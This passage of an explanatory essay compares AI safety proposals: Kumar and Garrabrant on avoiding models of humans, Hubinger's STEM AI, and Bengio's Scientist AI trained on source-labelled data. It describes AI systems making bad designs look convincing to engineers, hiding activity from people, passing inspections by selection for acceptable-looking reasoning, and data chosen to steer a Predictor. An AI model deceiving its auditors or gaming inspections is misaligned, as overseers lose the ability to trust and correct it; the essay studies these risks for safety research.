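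In a hypothetical example, a system produces 100 designs, of which 20 are good, and the engineers approve 90% of the good ones. If the system knows nothing about the engineers, they also approve 10% of the bad designs. They approve 18 good designs and 8 bad ones, so 69% of the approved designs are good. If the system knows how to make a bad design look convincing, they might approve 60% of the bad ones. They would then approve 18 good designs and 48 bad ones, so only 27% would be good.

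Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem as mutual information between the system's outputs and the auditing process. That measure is slightly too broad, because a good system and a good auditor will also agree whenever both are right. The danger comes from information about the auditor's mistakes. Their comparison with exams is clearer, since a high score means less if the student studied past tests instead of the subject.

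Some of this danger remains even without a human model. If the engineers reject every design that looks wrong and debug the system until its designs look right, they may select for designs that fool them. Kumar and Garrabrant expect this pressure to be weaker because it acts only when people step in, whereas a system with a human model can tailor every output.

They also argue that models of humans make failures worse. A system that hides its activity or breaks into a secure computer has to anticipate what people will overlook, which is much easier with a good psychological model. A simple programming error, such as accidentally reversing the sign of the system's objective, could also do more damage. A system built to solve puzzles would then fail at puzzles, but one built around human preferences might pursue what people least want.

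Two of their other concerns are more speculative. A sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-directed people might develop goal-directed parts of its own. They think human models add only a little to the second risk.

### STEM AI

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes STEM AI, a system built without models of humans. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also inspect its internal workings with transparency tools to check that it wasn't modelling anything else. Hubinger hopes that avoiding models of humans would also make it easier to prevent the system from developing dangerous goals, since modelling agents such as humans may make a system more like an agent.

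Hubinger identifies two serious weaknesses. A model that reasons only about its assigned problems could still create another model that reasons about the outside world. STEM AI also couldn't help with alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, because its safety depends on not reasoning about people. It might therefore speed up the technology needed to build more powerful AI without making that AI safer. Still, solving problems such as protein folding could be valuable enough to justify building it.

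A neutral claim database would be an attractive training set for such a system because it covers far more of science than abstract problems do. But the developer would have to choose the fields carefully. Psychology and economics papers are about how people think and make decisions, so a perfect extractor would turn them into an explicit model of humans. Medicine isn't entirely safe either. The finding that spin raises experts' ratings of cancer treatments is a plain factual claim that someone could use to mislead a doctor.

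### How much the remaining traces matter

Kumar and Garrabrant concede that even tasks that seem independent of people reveal some information about human motivations. A transit network has to suit its passengers, and an abstract puzzle contains information about its designer. They cite work by Shah and colleagues in which an algorithm inferred Alice's preferences from an unbroken vase. A claim database similarly reveals some information about researchers' motivations.

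How much this matters depends on what a system could do with the information. A model could learn from a cluster of P values just below 0.05 that significant results are more likely to be published. Misleading a particular reader requires different knowledge, such as what she already believes, which numbers she will check and what kind of argument reassures her. Claims about melting points and migraine days contain almost none of that, so a model trained only on such claims would probably be bad at manipulating people.

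The traces are a bigger problem for audits. Published results have already passed review, so a model trained on them can learn roughly what reviewers accept, and that may be enough to get past them. Suppose developers train a model on published claims and ask it to design the next migraine trial. Most of the trials in its data compared a new drug with 20 mg of ordanil for twelve weeks, so it proposes the same. Experienced reviewers approve the design because it resembles trials they have approved before. The model has no representation of the reviewers and isn't trying to deceive them, but its design repeats whatever flaws they missed in the earlier trials.

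The model's knowledge of the reviewers would still be limited, because it sees only the answers that passed. Auditors can also use fair experiments, whose results don't depend on reviewers' tastes. They could run a new trial with ordanil at 40 mg, or compare a neural network with a stronger solver, as McGreivy and Hakim did. But experiments are slow and expensive, so people will probably continue to judge many of an AI system's proposals by reading them.

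### What developers would give up

Rohin Shah, the first author of the vase study, discussed human models with Garrabrant and was less enthusiastic about avoiding them. His main objection is that avoiding them also rules out a kind of oversight that could plausibly make AI much safer. If people inspect a system's reasoning during training and correct what they dislike, the system is likely to learn about people to satisfy them. Shah also thinks it much less likely that anyone will find a workable path to safe AI with very little human modelling. He does favour steering AI towards fields such as physics and engineering rather than sales and marketing.

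Garrabrant replied that manipulation and poorly supervised reasoning are different risks, so both deserve some effort, and that researchers had neglected work on avoiding human models. This is a reasonable argument for studying systems that avoid human models, but it doesn't show that they would be safer overall.

Shah's objection is hard for STEM AI to avoid because STEM AI relies on people inspecting the model's thinking. The model learns nothing from an inspection if the developers don't act on what they find. But if they retrain it whenever they find something worrying, they select for models whose thinking looks acceptable to them. They could reduce this problem by reserving some inspection methods for a final check and never using those results in training.

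Usefulness is another difficulty. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that someone still has to turn what people want into a precise task that doesn't refer to people, and that this step is hard to automate without a model of humans. "Find a molecule that binds to this receptor" is such a task, but "find a treatment that patients will be willing to take" still refers to people.

### Labelling who said what

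LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, takes almost the opposite approach. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson et al., 2026) describes a proposed system called Scientist AI, which would learn a great deal about people. Its central component, the Predictor, would estimate the probability that a statement is true.

The proposal depends on contextualization, a way of rewriting the training data so that every record is true. Bengio (2025), in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, calls the same process "truthification". It produces two kinds of record, each with its own syntax:

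- A factual observation contains a direct measurement, the output of a computation that someone has run, or a proven statement.
- A communication act states that a particular source said or wrote something, and includes the place and date.

Communication acts are the default, and Bengio includes claims in scientific papers among them. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. His claim is false, but it is true that he wrote it. They argue that if the internet filled with claims that the Earth is flat, a model trained on contextualized data would learn more about the people making those claims, but would not necessarily become more likely to endorse the claims.

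For a scientific claim, training would work roughly as follows:

1. The database contains a communication act, such as "Belcitran's manufacturer wrote in 2025 that belcitran works better than ordanil."
2. A component called the Explainer proposes statements that could explain why the manufacturer wrote this. It must include the claim itself, "Belcitran works better than ordanil", and it can add others, such as "The manufacturer wanted belcitran to win."
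3. The Predictor assigns probabilities to these statements, and training adjusts the Predictor so that they account better for the records.
4. After training, a user can ask in factual syntax whether belcitran works better. The answer should be the Predictor's own estimate, which may differ from what the manufacturer or a typical doctor would say.

A research team's motives affect how strong its claim is as evidence. Suppose the Predictor starts with a 50% probability that belcitran works better. A team looking for the best drug would report a win 80% of the time if belcitran were better and 5% of the time if it weren't, so its report should raise the probability to 94%. A team promoting belcitran with weak comparisons might report a win 90% of the time if it were better and 60% of the time if it weren't, so the same report should raise the probability to only 60%. A model that couldn't represent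 motives would have to average over the two kinds of team or use a cruder clue, such as the company's name.

Bengio and colleagues accept that nobody can observe intentions directly, so the Predictor could only estimate how probable each one is. They suggest starting from a broad set of possible explanations and favouring those with shorter descriptions. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument suggests that this wouldn't be enough to distinguish a goal from its opposite. The Predictor might do better than this because it would also learn from text in which people explain one another's motives, but it would then rely on those people's assumptions about what behaviour is sensible.

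### Knowing people without having a stake

Kumar and Garrabrant's concerns apply fully to Scientist AI, since it would have a detailed model of humans. LawZero's solution is to avoid giving the system any reason to use that model against people. Bengio and colleagues require that training reward the Predictor only for how well it explains a fixed dataset, and never for its answers' effects on the world. This requirement, which they call consequence invariance, also prohibits choosing between versions of the Predictor according to their effects after release.

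They argue that a Predictor could cause serious harm only through many coordinated errors. In one example, the Predictor checks the replies of a mental-health chatbot. To harm 100 users who each need 100 dangerous replies, it would have to misjudge 10,000 replies in the same direction. Their main theorem limits the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor:

P(dangerous) ≤ C × R

To define R, they group randomly initialized Predictors by how well they fit the training objective. R is the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any group, and C caps the factor by which training can increase that share. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability would be at most one in a million.

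The proof is straightforward, but nobody can calculate C or R directly for a realistic system. The case for safety therefore rests on informal arguments that both are small. Bengio and colleagues also exclude deliberate misuse and honest mistakes from the theorem.

For public use, Fornasiere and colleagues suggest allowing only questions in factual syntax and blocking questions about how agents behave. Users then couldn't directly ask the system how to persuade someone. But the system would still contain the human model, and the restriction would protect people only as long as the filters worked.

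### When a true claim leaves something out

Take the earlier case in which the belcitran team found no difference in pain and published only the result for migraine days. The two designs would treat that true claim differently:

| | Pooled claims without sources | Contextualized records |
|---|---|---|
| What the database contains | Belcitran reduced monthly migraine days by 4.1, against 3.2 with ordanil | The belcitran team reported this result in a named journal on a given date |
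| What a model can learn about the team | Little, unless details such as the drug's name link its claims | Its track record, and possibly its motives |
| How the model can allow for bias | By using patterns across the whole field | By also giving less weight to this team's reports |
| The pain result | Missing | Missing |

A source label can give a model reason to suspect that the source left something out, but it doesn't list what is missing. The model can't tell from the label whether the team measured pain and hid the result or never measured it. To find out, it would still need the trial's registration, which contextualization would store as an earlier statement by the team that it planned to measure pain.

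Bengio and colleagues' mathematics allows a model to learn from omissions. For each item in the dataset, a "selection variable" represents which statement was included. In principle, the Predictor should account for why a claim about migraine days entered the data and a claim about pain didn't.

Suppose half of all new migraine drugs reduce pain. Teams publish a pain result 90% of the time if the drug reduces pain and 30% of the time if it doesn't. If a team publishes nothing about pain, the probability that its drug reduces pain falls from 50% to 12.5%. This is useful but only an estimate, and to make it the Predictor would need good information about how often teams leave out pain results. Bengio and colleagues say their theorems don't settle whether the data contain enough information to assess the relevant hazards.

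Selective reporting could also enter through the factual observations. Bengio and colleagues want these to include data from medical studies. A company could release accurate measurements of migraine days and withhold its pain scores, and every number it released could qualify as a factual observation. Bengio and colleagues' definition requires source details for communication acts but not for factual observations, so the company's data might lack a source label when one is needed. Developers could fix this by recording who made and released each measurement.

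Someone also has to decide which claims to state as facts. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" as an example of a factual statement. The evidence for this claim is overwhelming, but the claim is neither a direct measurement nor a mathematical proof. Writing a less certain claim in factual syntax would add the judgement of whoever chose that syntax to the training data.

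The safety argument also assumes that nobody has chosen the data to steer what happens when people use the Predictor. Bengio and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis. Most existing selective reporting probably doesn't violate this assumption, because researchers had human readers in mind. But if doctors started to rely on Scientist AI, drug companies would have an incentive to publish whatever made it favour their products.

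### What developers have built and tested

Kumar and Garrabrant's case and the STEM AI proposal are arguments not backed by experiments. LawZero's proposal is much more detailed, but as of July 2026 its main paper specified what contextualization must achieve and didn't include a finished algorithm. Fornasiere and colleagues describe the work as under way, with tests of each component at increasing scales. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), which announced the paper, says the safety case depends on assumptions and isn't an absolute guarantee.

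Bengio and colleagues propose several tests of those assumptions. Researchers could ask about the same claim in factual and communication syntax, or in different wordings and languages, and check whether the answers are consistent. They could also fine-tune an existing language model on contextualized data and see whether it became safer or reasoned more accurately. The Predictor wouldn't start from an existing language model, so the results of fine-tuning would be indirect evidence.

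When an audience member asked Bengio what might be hardest, he said the meaning of the unobserved statements could drift. For instance, "Belcitran works better", written in factual syntax, might come to mean "Experts would say that belcitran works better." The Predictor would then be imitating people again, even though the labels still looked correct.

Researchers have already designed simpler source-labelled databases for other purposes. *ScholarStack* (2026) describes a system that supplies AI research agents with scientific facts, each stored with its conditions and the sentences that support it. Each fact records what the source asserted, but the system doesn't certify that it is true. A language model extracts the facts, and further checks compare them with the cited sentences to catch wrong attributions and lost qualifications. These checks could catch the model misreporting the belcitran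 trial but not the missing pain result, because an accurate copy of a selective report would pass.
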